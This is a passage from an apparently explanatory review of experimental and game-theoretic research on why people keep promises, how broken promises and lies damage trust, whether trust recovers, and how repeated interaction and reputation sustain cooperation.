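The Rome result is nearly the opposite of Vanberg's. The difference between 74 and 70 percent could easily be chance, so whose promise it was didn't seem to matter. But promisers rolled significantly less often for strangers who had received no promise, as guilt aversion predicts.

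Dufwenberg helped propose guilt aversion, but the three had not always found in its favour. In 2019, with Francesco Passarelli, they ran a variant of Vanberg's game and reached the same conclusion as Vanberg. They suggest that the type of conversation explains the difference. Vanberg's pairs could strike a deal, in which each promised to Roll if the other did, and people may feel more bound by a deal with a particular person than by a one-sided assurance. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. They also note that the students came from different countries, and that a proper comparison would require running both games in the same place.

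### Changing what the partner expects

Another way to separate the explanations is to change only what the partner can expect, keeping the partner and the promise the same. *Promises and Expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2014) illustrates this with a merchant who promises to ship goods through a canal that political tensions may close. If the canal will probably be closed, the buyer expects little from the same promise, so the merchant has less to feel guilty about if the goods don't arrive.

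In an experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, a sender could write to a recipient, who then decided whether to rely on the sender. Chance then determined whether the sender would be able to deliver, with a probability of either 5/6 or 1/6. Delivering in full left the sender with $10 and the recipient with $12, while delivering nothing left the sender with $14 and the recipient with $0. Senders could also deliver a quarter, a half or three quarters. Each sender said what they would do under both probabilities if delivery turned out to be possible.

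Senders who had promised delivered 59 percent of the full amount when delivery had been likely and 54 percent when it had been unlikely. The difference is small but statistically significant, and there was no significant difference among senders who hadn't promised. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about disappointing others only if their own promise raised the expectation. That would explain Vanberg's result, since somebody else had raised the strangers' expectations. It would also explain why Tore Ellingsen and three co-authors found in 2010 that telling people what their partners expected, with no promise involved, had no effect on their choices. It doesn't explain the Rome result, where promisers responded to expectations that another person had raised.

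Guilt also seems to explain only a small part of why promisers deliver. In Ederer and Stremitzer's model, guilt disappears once the recipient gets as much as expected. When delivery is unlikely, even a recipient who fully believes the promise can expect only $2 on average, from a one-in-six chance of $12. Promisers in that situation delivered $6.48, so guilt over disappointed expectations can't account for most of it. Ordinary generosity may account for a lot, because senders who had promised nothing still delivered about 38 percent of the full amount, or some $4.50.

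### Perhaps cooperative people just promise more

Guilt aversion and commitment both assume that making a promise changes what people do. The Rome experiment contains some evidence that it may have little or no effect. When B's faced a stranger who had received no promise, those who had made a promise to someone else rolled 59 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had made no promise. Neither group owed the stranger anything, and both thought the stranger expected about the same, so the most likely reason for the gap is that people who make promises are more cooperative to begin with.

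The clearest case for this view comes from Ismayilov and Potters, two researchers who changed their minds. In *Promises as Commitments* (2012), they had 108 B's in the Netherlands write messages, then delivered a randomly chosen half of the messages. Before deciding whether to Roll, each B learned whether A would see their message.

| | B had promised | B had not promised |
|---|---|---|
| A received the message | 59% rolled | 45% rolled |
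| A never saw the message | 39% rolled | 11% rolled |

B's who made promises rolled much more often than the others, even when A never saw the promise and so couldn't be disappointed if it was broken. Ismayilov and Potters took this as evidence that people feel bound by a promise even if nobody reads it. They then ran more sessions in which B's could write to A but could not make promises. Cooperation should have fallen if promises had been making people more trustworthy, but it didn't. The published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015), therefore concludes that promises don't make people trustworthy and that cooperators are more likely to send them.

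A promise would be useful evidence for A even if it had no effect on B. In Charness and Dufwenberg's two sets of sessions with messages from B, 73 percent of the B's who rolled had promised to, compared with 26 percent of those who didn't roll. By Bayes' rule, an A who learns of a promise should nearly triple their estimate of the odds that B will roll.

It is still unclear why the other 74 percent of the non-rollers didn't promise too, since a promise would have cost them nothing and made A more likely to go In. Ismayilov and Potters made the related argument in their earlier draft that this kind of sorting is hard to explain unless at least some people dislike breaking a promise. So even if promises don't change what people do afterwards, they may be informative because some people dislike breaking them.

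The evidence against a causal effect is strongest for one-sided messages like these, but Vanberg's 19-point gap between how promisers treated their own partner and how they treated a stranger is hard to explain by trustworthy people being more likely to make promises. Most likely, promises do bind some people, especially when two people make promises to each other, but the raw gap between promisers and others is much larger than the effect of promising.

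### Does it matter who can tell?

People might also keep promises because they don't want anyone to see them breaking one. The die hides B's choice from A, but an experimenter who collects the sheets could in principle work out who broke a promise. Under a double-blind procedure, not even the experimenter can link choices to people.

An early draft by Deck, Servátka and Tucker, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, reported double-blind results that were statistically indistinguishable from Charness and Dufwenberg's, and concluded that people keep promises for internal reasons. But their final paper, *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation* (2013), found that messages did not raise overall cooperation under either a double-blind or an ordinary procedure. The choice of procedure made no difference to overall cooperation either. We can learn little from this about whether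 people behave better when watched, because messages had no effect for secrecy to remove. The results do show that the 20-point rise in Santa Barbara doesn't appear everywhere.

More recent work finds that being seen to break a promise does matter. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) had pairs of British students exchange promises to choose £6 for each of them over £10 for the chooser and nothing for the other. Students could choose only if they finished a simple counting task before a timer ran out. Otherwise, the computer chose for them at random. In some sessions the timer left ample time, so a selfish outcome was obviously deliberate. In others it could run out at any moment, so a student who chose selfishly could blame the computer. Students learned which rule applied only after making their promises.

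Among students who had exchanged promises, 24 percent broke them when blame was obvious, and 51 percent did when the computer provided an excuse. Roughly a quarter of these promisers seem to have kept their word only because their partner would know if they broke it. Promises still did some good when people had an excuse, since 38 percent of all students in those sessions chose the equal split, compared with 19 percent in similar sessions without communication. Grubiak also looked for signs that students worked slowly in the hope that the computer would make the selfish choice for them, and found none.

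The die in the trust game also provides an excuse, but 79 percent of promisers there rolled anyway. The gap between the two figures suggests that having an excuse matters less for some promises than for others, though it is weak evidence because the games and messages were different.

### Ready-made promises and requested ones

The B's in Santa Barbara had to think of making a promise and then find words for it. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) removed both steps by giving each B two sheets of paper, one blank and one reading "I promise to choose Roll". B put one in an envelope for A. The game was otherwise the same as the $5 version.

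| | Promise in B's own words | Ready-made promise |
|---|---|---|
| B's who promised | 57% | 85% |
| Promisers who rolled | 75% | 61% |
| A's who went In after a promise | 92% | 56% |
| Share of all pairs with In and Roll | 50% | 29% |

A's went In 56 percent of the time after receiving a ready-made promise, the same rate as in the sessions without messages. Both players cooperated in 29 percent of pairs, compared with 20 percent without messages, a difference too small to rule out chance. A's were slightly too sceptical, since 61 percent of these promisers rolled, more than the 50 percent needed to make going In worthwhile.

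Charness and Dufwenberg think the results mostly favour guilt aversion. If B's simply dislike breaking their word, whatever A expects, a promise should work equally well however it is made. Under guilt aversion, a printed sheet that doesn't raise A's hopes should create little guilt. Sorting could also explain the result, because when 85 percent of B's send the same sheet, A's learn little from it about any one of them. The ready-made sessions also included a written reminder that the promise was not binding, which may have put some A's off. The original instructions had no such reminder.

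Printed promises sometimes work, however. Grubiak's students also chose from ready-made messages, and where blame was obvious, the share choosing the equal split rose from 21 percent without communication to 59 percent with it. These promises may have worked better because they were mutual. The opening message offered a promise if the partner made the same one, which is close to the informal deal that Di Bartolomeo and colleagues had in mind.

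Asking for a promise doesn't seem to make it more reliable. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (2017), Ismayilov and Potters let A request a promise from B before the game. Most A's asked, and nearly every B then promised. A's trusted these promises more than ones B's had volunteered, but B's were no more likely to keep them. A may learn less from a requested promise, despite trusting it more, because B's who wouldn't have volunteered a promise also make one when asked.

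### Teams and high stakes

Firms, governments and other groups make many promises. In *Teams promise but do not deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) had individuals and two-person teams play a trust game of this kind. Individuals cooperated more when they could make promises, as in earlier studies. Teams promised just as often but consistently broke their word.

One possible reason is that each teammate felt responsible for the other's earnings and broke the promise for the other's sake. To test this, the experimenters ran sessions in which teammates couldn't talk to each other. If concern for a teammate were the cause, these teams should still have broken their promises. Instead, they kept them more often than individuals did. Talking seems to have helped teammates justify the selfish choice to each other. This is discouraging for anyone relying on an organization's promise,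 since organizations usually discuss their decisions.

The stakes in these experiments are also low, but television game shows offer much larger ones. In the last round of the British programme Golden Balls, two contestants talk face to face about a jackpot often worth thousands of pounds, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, except that a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal.

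*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classifies what contestants said before choosing to split or steal by whether each statement was explicit and whether it was conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if you do" adds a condition, and "I didn't come here to steal" only implies a choice. Contestants who made conditional or implied statements were less likely to split than those who promised outright. The paper suggests that people who plan to steal still dislike lying, so they prefer words that they can later interpret as true. Someone who said "I'll split if you do" and then stole can claim to have doubted that the other contestant would split.

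These contestants chose their own words, so the study can't show that getting someone to promise outright would make them split. A listener can still learn something from the wording, at least until people who plan to steal start promising outright too.

Researchers have struggled to measure the effect of promises in everyday life because they can't easily assign people to make them. The field experiment *I'll Be There* varied a few words in an email inviting people to take part in a study, which changed how many promised to come. If the wording affected attendance only by changing who promised, comparing attendance between the groups gives an estimate of the promises' effect. The estimate was positive but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

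### Communication in social dilemmas

Many more experiments have studied communication in general than promises, mostly in social dilemmas. These are games like the prisoner's dilemma, often with more than two players, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combined more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992. In games played once, face-to-face discussion raised the cooperation rate by more than 45 percentage points on average, about twice the effect of B's written messages in Santa Barbara.

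Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) also found a large effect, about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups. Neither analysis isolates the effect of promises, because people who talk face to face can also explain the game, appeal to fairness and get to like each other, any of which might raise cooperation. But nearly all the experiments on why people keep promises used written messages between strangers, so they may underestimate how well people keep promises made in person.

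## How does a broken promise damage trust, and can trust be repaired?

In most experiments on promise-keeping, players never met the same partner again, so they could not punish or avoid a partner who had broken a promise. Suppose instead that A will meet B again and can see what B chose, because no die roll hides it. A then has to decide how much to infer about B from one broken promise.

### A worked example

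The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 70 percent of B's are reliable and keep 95 percent of their promises, while the rest keep only 40 percent. A can't tell them apart at first, so A's trust in a new partner is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

which happens to be close to the 79 percent of promisers who rolled in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment.

Out of 1,000 new partners, 215 will break their first promise, and only 35 of those are reliable. A partner who breaks the first promise therefore has a 16 percent chance of being reliable, and A's trust falls to 0.49. The other 785 keep their first promise, and 665 of them are reliable, so one kept promise raises A's trust to 0.87. The same calculation gives A's trust after a longer series of promises.

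| What A has seen | Chance that B is reliable | A's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 0.785 |
| One kept promise | 85% | 0.87 |
| One broken promise | 16% | 0.49 |
| One broken, then one kept | 32% | 0.57 |
| One broken, then two kept | 52% | 0.69 |
| One broken, then three kept | 72% | 0.80 |
| Two broken promises | 2% | 0.41 |

The broken promise lowers A's trust by 0.30, while the kept one raises it by only 0.08. This can happen even if A is neither angry nor unfair, because a breach is much stronger evidence than a kept promise. Unreliable partners break promises 12 times as often as reliable ones (60 percent against 5), but reliable partners keep them only about 2.4 times as often as unreliable ones (95 percent against 40). The imbalance depends on promise-keeping being normal. Among people who broke most of their promises, a kept one could be the stronger evidence.

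### Why distrust preserves itself

When staying Out pays $5, A gains from going In only if A's trust is above 0.5. One broken promise lowers it to 0.49, so A stays Out. Three kept promises would raise A's trust above its starting level, but B has no chance to keep a promise while A stays Out. A's trust therefore stays at 0.49 for good, even if B is one of the 35 reliable partners.

Too much trust tends to correct itself, because a player A who overestimates B's trustworthiness chooses In, sees B break promises, and learns to trust less. A player A who underestimates B's trustworthiness chooses Out and so never sees whether B would have kept a promise. Mistaken distrust should therefore persist more often than mistaken trust.

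Giving B a second chance after a broken promise can be worth a short-term loss. At a trust of 0.49, going In once more costs A about 10 cents on average compared with staying Out. If B keeps the promise, A's trust rises to 0.57, and going In again is then worth 74 cents more than staying Out. B keeps the promise about half the time, so the second chance gains A about 26 cents overall if at least two rounds remain. An A who considers only the next round will miss this gain. After a second breach, another chance costs A 91 cents, and B would have to keep four promises in a row before going In paid more than staying Out.

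### Two selfish rounds, then good behaviour

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tracked the fall and recovery of trust among 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round the participant had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. Participants believed they had the same human partner throughout, but the experimenters had fixed the partner's choices in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in each of the next five.

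Participants differed only in the messages they received. Before each of the first two rounds, half received a handwritten note promising to return $12, and the other half received a sheet on which the partner had declined to write anything. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to always return $9, an apology, both, or neither.

The false promises worked at first. Participants who received them passed the money 66 percent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45 percent for the others. The table shows how often people passed it in rounds 3 to 6, when the partner was behaving well. (These rates follow from the earnings in the paper, since each pass adds $12 to what the pair earns.)

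| Message before round 3 | After two selfish acts alone | After the same acts with false promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% |

Every group that had received false promises trusted less than every group that had not, although the partner had acted the same way toward all of them. Smaller differences within a column mean little because each group had only 30 to 39 people. Even in the first two rounds, when the four groups without false promises had all been treated identically, their passing rates ranged from 32 to 58 percent.

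In round 3, a new promise raised the passing rate by 58 percentage points if the partner had not broken one before, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. By round 6 most of the 58-point advantage had gone, because participants who had received no promise had by then seen three fair returns. The promise therefore sped up a recovery in trust that good behaviour alone would have produced more slowly.

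From these rounds, Schweitzer and colleagues projected where trust would eventually settle. With no later message, the passing rate would reach about 89 percent after selfish acts alone and 52 percent after the same acts with false promises. A later promise and apology together would raise the lower figure to about 73 percent. They conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", but with only four rounds of data, it would be safer to say that trust had not recovered after three fair returns.

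Lying would also have cost the imaginary partner money fairly soon. Averaged over all the later messages, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds and $3.95 a round in the next four, or about $40 in total. A partner who simply took the money would have earned $8.53 a round and then $6.48, or about $43 in total.

The experiment's design made trust easier to recover, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. After each round, participants learned what their partner would have returned, even if they had not passed the money. Someone who stopped passing money after round 2 therefore still saw the fair returns that followed, whereas the A in the worked example would not. Outside the laboratory, a partner who wants to regain trust may first have to find a way to show the victim that they are behaving well. That is easier for a boss, whose conduct stays visible,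 than for a stranger whom the victim can avoid.

### What the simple model misses

The worked example can still explain this result, even though the same acts led to different levels of trust, because the words were different. Someone who takes the money after promising $12 has broken a promise as well as being selfish, and Bayes' rule allows A to treat that as stronger evidence of a bad partner.

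The model can also explain why the damage from false promises appeared late. Among participants who received no new message, those who had received false promises passed the money about as often in round 3 as those who had not. A gap opened only as the partner behaved well, reaching 15 points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6. In the worked example, trust can't fall below 0.40, because even unreliable partners keep 40% of their promises. Trust is therefore almost the same after two breaches (0.41) as after four (0.40), but it takes six kept promises to undo two breaches and twelve to undo four. If a lie counts as additional bad evidence, the damage may show up mainly in how slowly trust returns.

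However, distrust can't be permanent in this model. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that B is reliable by the same 2.4, so enough kept promises will outweigh any number of breaches. If the projected gap is real, A must believe something that stops good behaviour from counting as evidence that B is reliable.

A belief about motive could explain why a broken promise does lasting damage to trust. Suppose A suspects that B is a schemer, who keeps promises as faithfully as a reliable partner until there is enough to gain from breaking one. Kept promises can't help A tell which kind of partner B is, so if A thinks B is ten times as likely to be a schemer as to be reliable, A will think the same after a hundred of them. Two selfish acts might be greed or carelessness, but writing "I'll really return $12 this time" and then returning nothing looks planned. Schweitzer and colleagues similarly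 suggest that the false messages made the selfish acts look intentional. Participants did seem alert to scheming, because they passed the money significantly less often once they learned that a round was the last.

(There is also a less interesting possibility. More of the people who received false promises had passed their money, so more of them had actually lost it, and some of their distrust may come from the loss.)

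Motive also seems to matter. *Beyond Belief*, a working paper by Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray (2008), describes an earlier finding that trust falls when people think a breach was deliberate, and that a breach does less harm when they think the other person was unable to do better. The carpenter with the broken van is probably an example of the second case. To include this in the worked example, A would need separate estimates of B's ability and willingness to keep a promise, and would have to decide which of them a breach should lower.

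### Do apologies help?

Schweitzer and colleagues tested an apology that admitted fault and expressed regret, but it had no significant effect. When there had been no false promises, it raised the passing rate in the next round by about 6 points, which could easily be chance. They had expected the apology to work, and suggest that it may have failed because it offered no compensation or explanation and didn't mention the lies, since they used the same words in every group.

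The apology contained no promise about future behavior, which the experiment tested separately. The promise helped restore trust but the apology didn't, which makes sense if the listener mainly wants to know what the partner will do next. Admitting that taking the money was wrong is weak evidence about that, particularly when the partner loses nothing by admitting it.

Apologizing can even restore less trust than denying the accusation. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and three co-authors, people judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return, who either denied it or apologized and said it would not happen again. They trusted the candidate more after an apology if the accusation was of incompetence, but more after a denial if it was of dishonesty. An apology for a mistake suggests that the person will be more careful, while an apology for dishonesty confirms that the person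 was dishonest. This gives people who break promises on purpose a reason to deny it.

Other experiments have found that apologies and offers of compensation help restore cooperation. One reason for the different results may be that the partner in *Promises and lies* took the money in the first round, before showing any good behaviour that could offset it.

### Breaches at the start do more harm

In the worked example, A's trust ends up the same whether the broken promise comes before the three kept ones or after them. With people, the order seems to matter.

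Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program they believed was another person. Nobody promised anything, so the breaches were plain defections. The program defected in two successive rounds, then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did. The defections came at the start, after 5 rounds of cooperation or after 10. A comparison group had a partner that never defected. After 20 of the 30 rounds, the students learned that 10 were left. The table shows how often they cooperated in those last 10 rounds, in a first experiment with 138 students and a second with 108.

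| When the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Defections at the start still had an effect after 20 rounds of unbroken cooperation, while defections in rounds 11 and 12 had no visible effect after the same number of cooperative rounds. Students who met the later defections had seen 10 more cooperative choices in total, but that shouldn't matter much, because six kept promises cancel two broken ones in the worked example and every student here had seen at least 20 cooperative choices since the defections.

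In the second experiment, students also reported what they thought of their partner and how angry they were, starting just after the breach. Their opinion of the partner at that moment statistically accounted for the effect of timing, but their anger did not. This fits the idea that people form an impression early and use it to interpret later behavior. They would then see a defection after ten cooperative choices as a lapse, but might suspect the motives of someone who defected at the start and cooperated later.

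Distrust may not be the whole explanation, though. The program never retaliated, so a student who kept defecting earned more than one who cooperated. Students whose partner defected at the start may have defected for longer in response, which would have made them more likely to discover that defecting earned more.

Later breaches also seemed to do some lasting harm. Defecting is safest in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond, so Lount and colleagues treat cooperation in that round as the clearest sign of trust. In the first experiment, 62 percent of students whose partner had never defected cooperated in the last round, compared with 53 percent after defections at the start and 49 percent after defections in rounds 11 and 12. The difference between students who had experienced a breach and those who had not was statistically significant only when the researchers combined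 the two experiments, and even then barely. If the difference is real, it suggests that people can go back to cooperating because it benefits them, without fully trusting the partner again.

### Can people change?

In the worked example, A assumes that B's character is fixed. Suppose instead that A thinks an unreliable partner might reform after being caught. Even a 3 percent chance of reform would lift A's trust after one breach back above 0.5, and a 20 percent chance would lift it to 0.58. A would then go In again and see what B does.

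Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, changed this belief experimentally. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, volunteers first read an essay arguing either that people can become more ethical or that moral character is fixed. They then played the same kind of $6 game with a computerized partner, which kept the money several times before apologizing and promising to do better. Volunteers who had read that people can change were more likely to trust the partner again. Because the participants had different beliefs about people in general before they knew anything about this partner, the same record of behaviour can justify different levels of trust.

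Believing that character is fixed doesn't always make people less forgiving. In *Beyond Belief*, people learned after a negotiation that the other side had deceived them. Those whom the experimenters had led to see negotiating ability as fixed kept trusting the deceiver, while those who thought it could change trusted the deceiver less. *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception* reports the same pattern in ratings of the deceiver's integrity.

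These results seem to conflict with the 2010 experiment, but in both cases people who thought of traits as fixed stuck to their first impression. In the $6 game, the first thing they learned about the partner was bad, while in the negotiation they learned of the deception only after forming an opinion. The comparison is loose, since a belief about negotiating ability isn't a belief about moral character, but it fits the finding that breaches at the start do the most harm.

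### Punishing a liar

A victim may also want to hurt the person who lied. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) studied 110 pairs of students who divided four sums of money. In each round, a proposer offered the responder a share. The responder could accept it or take a small fixed payment instead, and if they took the payment, the proposer got nothing. Some responders didn't know the size of the sum, so a proposer could pretend it was small. After two rounds, some of these responders learned the truth.

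In round 3 the sum was $25 and the fixed payment was $5. Responders accepted 36 percent of offers from proposers whose lies had been exposed, and 79 percent from proposers who had lied without being found out. The exposed liars actually offered more on average, half of the money compared with 45 percent from the others. Rejecting offers cost responders money. Those who had learned of a lie earned an average of $6.45 in that round, while those who had not earned $11.05. The percentages are rough because there were only 11 exposed liars and 14 unexposed ones.

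Lower trust can't explain these rejections, because a responder who accepts an offer is certain to get the money, whatever the proposer's character. The proposers also lied about the size of the sum, not about what they would do. But the pairs had one more round to play, so some responders may have rejected offers in the hope of a better one next time.

In *Truth or Consequences*, Brandts and Charness (2003) removed that motive by having people meet at most once. One player announced which of two actions they intended to take, and the announcement could be false. If that player then took the selfish action, they could end up with 12 units and the other player with 3. The other player could accept this or give up 1 unit to cut both of them to 2. Players were more than twice as likely to make that cut after a false announcement as after a truthful announcement of the selfish action. The money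 at stake was the same in both cases, so people were paying to punish the deception itself. Such punishment can discourage lying, but it also adds to the victim's losses, since the victim may already have lost money through the lie.

### Lies that help the listener

All of the liars so far lied for their own benefit. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argue that earlier research had confused the effect of deception with the effect of selfishness. In their first experiment, a sender who lied to the participant about a coin flip gave up 25 cents so that the participant could get $1. If the sender told the truth, the participant got nothing. Participants learned what the sender had done, then decided whether to pass the sender money in a trust game. Fifty-six percent trusted a sender who had lied to help them, compared with 32 percent who trusted one who had told the selfish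 truth.

That comparison mixes kindness with lying, so a later experiment varied them separately. When the partner had been kind, 48 percent of participants trusted a liar and 47 percent trusted a truth-teller. When the partner had been selfish, the figures were 24 and 26 percent. Only the motive affected whether people passed the money. This is consistent with the harm from false promises in *Promises and lies*, where the lies were selfish and may have made the partner's motives look worse. In another of Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, people did rate selfish liars as less benevolent than selfish truth-tellers.

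Passing money in a trust game mainly shows whether people expect kindness. Levine and Schweitzer designed a different game to measure whether people believe what they are told. Participants first saw a partner either tell four helpful lies or tell the truth four times when a lie would have helped someone. The partner then stated whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money. Participants could rely on the statement, earning $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, or check it and earn $1 for certain.

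| | Partner had told helpful lies | Partner had told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money in the trust game | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the partner's statement | 37% | 57% |

The same lies raised one kind of trust and lowered the other. They were lies about facts, so the result may not carry over exactly to promises. Still, somebody who says "I'll be there on Friday" to spare the client's feelings, and then doesn't come, could plausibly seem kind but be harder to believe the next time they promise to come. Arranging cooperation in advance depends on being believed, even for people with good intentions.

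## Can the prospect of future dealings keep agents honest?

The imaginary partner who lied in *Promises and lies* would have earned more for two rounds and less for the next four. An agent that can foresee such a loss has a selfish reason to keep its word, if it cares enough about the later rounds.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each can see what the other did. Both promise to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect forever after that, a strategy game theorists call Grim. Let *δ* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A point two rounds away counts for *δ*², and so on.

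If the partner plays Grim, keeping the promise is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

and breaking it now is worth

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Keeping it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which means

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So if the game has at least an even chance of continuing after each round, a purely selfish player can afford to be honest.

Repetition also changes what kind of promise this is. Suppose *δ* is 0.75 and each player chooses at the start either to play Grim or to always defect. The table shows each player's expected total payoff over the whole game, with the row player's listed first.

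| | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Grim** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Player always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This game is a stag hunt. As in Aumann's version, a promise to play the cooperative strategy is self-committing but not self-signalling, though the risk of trusting is much smaller here. Grim is the better choice if the partner has at least a 20 percent chance of playing it. This threshold rises to 50 percent when *δ* is 0.6 and falls to about 6 percent when *δ* is 0.9.

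### Why the theory allows honesty without predicting it

Always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. Many other patterns are also equilibria, a general result called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium.

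Constant cooperation qualifies, giving each player 3 points per round. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round. The exploited player then averages 2 points and the exploiter about 3.7, and the exploited player accepts this because protesting would bring only 1. Players could also take turns exploiting each other, which is sustainable with a *δ* as low as 0.25. The theorem does not predict which of these patterns two people will settle on.

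A threat to punish also has to be believable. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishers must want to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma this is easy, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect anyway. If punishing leaves the punisher worse off, others may have to punish anyone who holds back, and also anyone who fails to punish those holdouts.

### What people do in repeated games

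Laboratory games cannot go on forever, so experimenters end each one at random. A 25 percent chance of stopping after each round makes *δ* 0.75. When a game ends, people start a new one with a new partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering about 157,000 choices by 2,415 participants. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, depending on whether *δ* was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

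| | *δ* too low | *δ* high enough |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

People learned to stop cooperating where cooperation couldn't last, but about half still didn't cooperate where it could. Results above the threshold varied widely between experiments. In two experiments with a 7/8 chance of continuing, first-round cooperation in the seventh game was 86 percent in one and only about a third in the other, which had a much larger loss for cooperating with a defector.

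That loss doesn't appear in the formula for the threshold, which assumes that the partner will cooperate, but it matters to somebody who isn't sure. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore looked at how likely a partner must be to play Grim before Grim is worth playing, which was 20 percent in the example above. Where 50 percent or less was enough, 63 percent of people cooperated at the start of the fifteenth game, compared with 20 percent where it wasn't. Cooperation was very common only when a much smaller probability was enough. For the payoffs used here, requiring that 50 percent be enough raises the threshold for *δ* from 0.5 to 0.6.

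People were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner if their last one had opened by cooperating. The next partner was usually a different person, so a defector damages people's trust in strangers who have done nothing wrong.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round 10, no later rounds remain, so selfish players defect whatever they have promised. Both know this in advance, so cooperating in round 9 would gain them nothing, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they break the agreement from the start.

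Real players don't reason back that far, but a known end does affect how they play. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated more in games with a random ending than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette call a collapse of cooperation near the end a hallmark of fixed-length games. They also cite an experiment in which a random ending didn't raise overall contributions to a shared fund, although contributions fell less steeply by the last round.

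Unravelling is also fragile in theory, because it requires both players to know which round is last, to know that the other knows it, and so on. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from this shared certainty is enough to make cooperation possible again.

Doubt about the partner's character can have the same effect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, imagine that A thinks B is probably selfish, but allows a small chance that B plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever A did last. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

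1. If a selfish B ever departs from tit-for-tat, A learns that B is selfish. The game then unravels and both defect to the end.
2. With many rounds left, A has a lot to gain if B really does play tit-for-tat. Trying costs little, because A can stop at B's first defection.
3. A selfish B can therefore expect a long run of cooperation from A, which is worth more than the gain from a single defection. So B imitates tit-for-tat until the end is fairly near.

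With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and if A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is a tit-for-tat player, the proof guarantees that a selfish B will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so B may well hold out longer. The 62 rounds don't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, B would play tit-for-tat for more than 900 of them, and A would learn nothing from those rounds about whether B is selfish.

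The doubt doesn't have to be genuine. If A knows that B is selfish but B isn't sure that A knows, B will keep pretending otherwise and A will pretend to believe it, because both do better that way. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how they play.

But the model's prediction depends on what A suspects. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a theorist can get any outcome the folk theorem allows by changing the kind of unselfish or irrational player A suspects, while keeping the probability of that player tiny. So reputation narrows the possible outcomes only if there is some reason to think people suspect tit-for-tat in particular.

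### Spending a good reputation

Someone who behaves well only to keep a partner's trust will stop when something else is worth more to them. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent whose motives others are unsure of and who can show reliability only through actions. Such an agent benefits from building credibility by being consistently useful, and in some situations it also benefits from exploiting that credibility.

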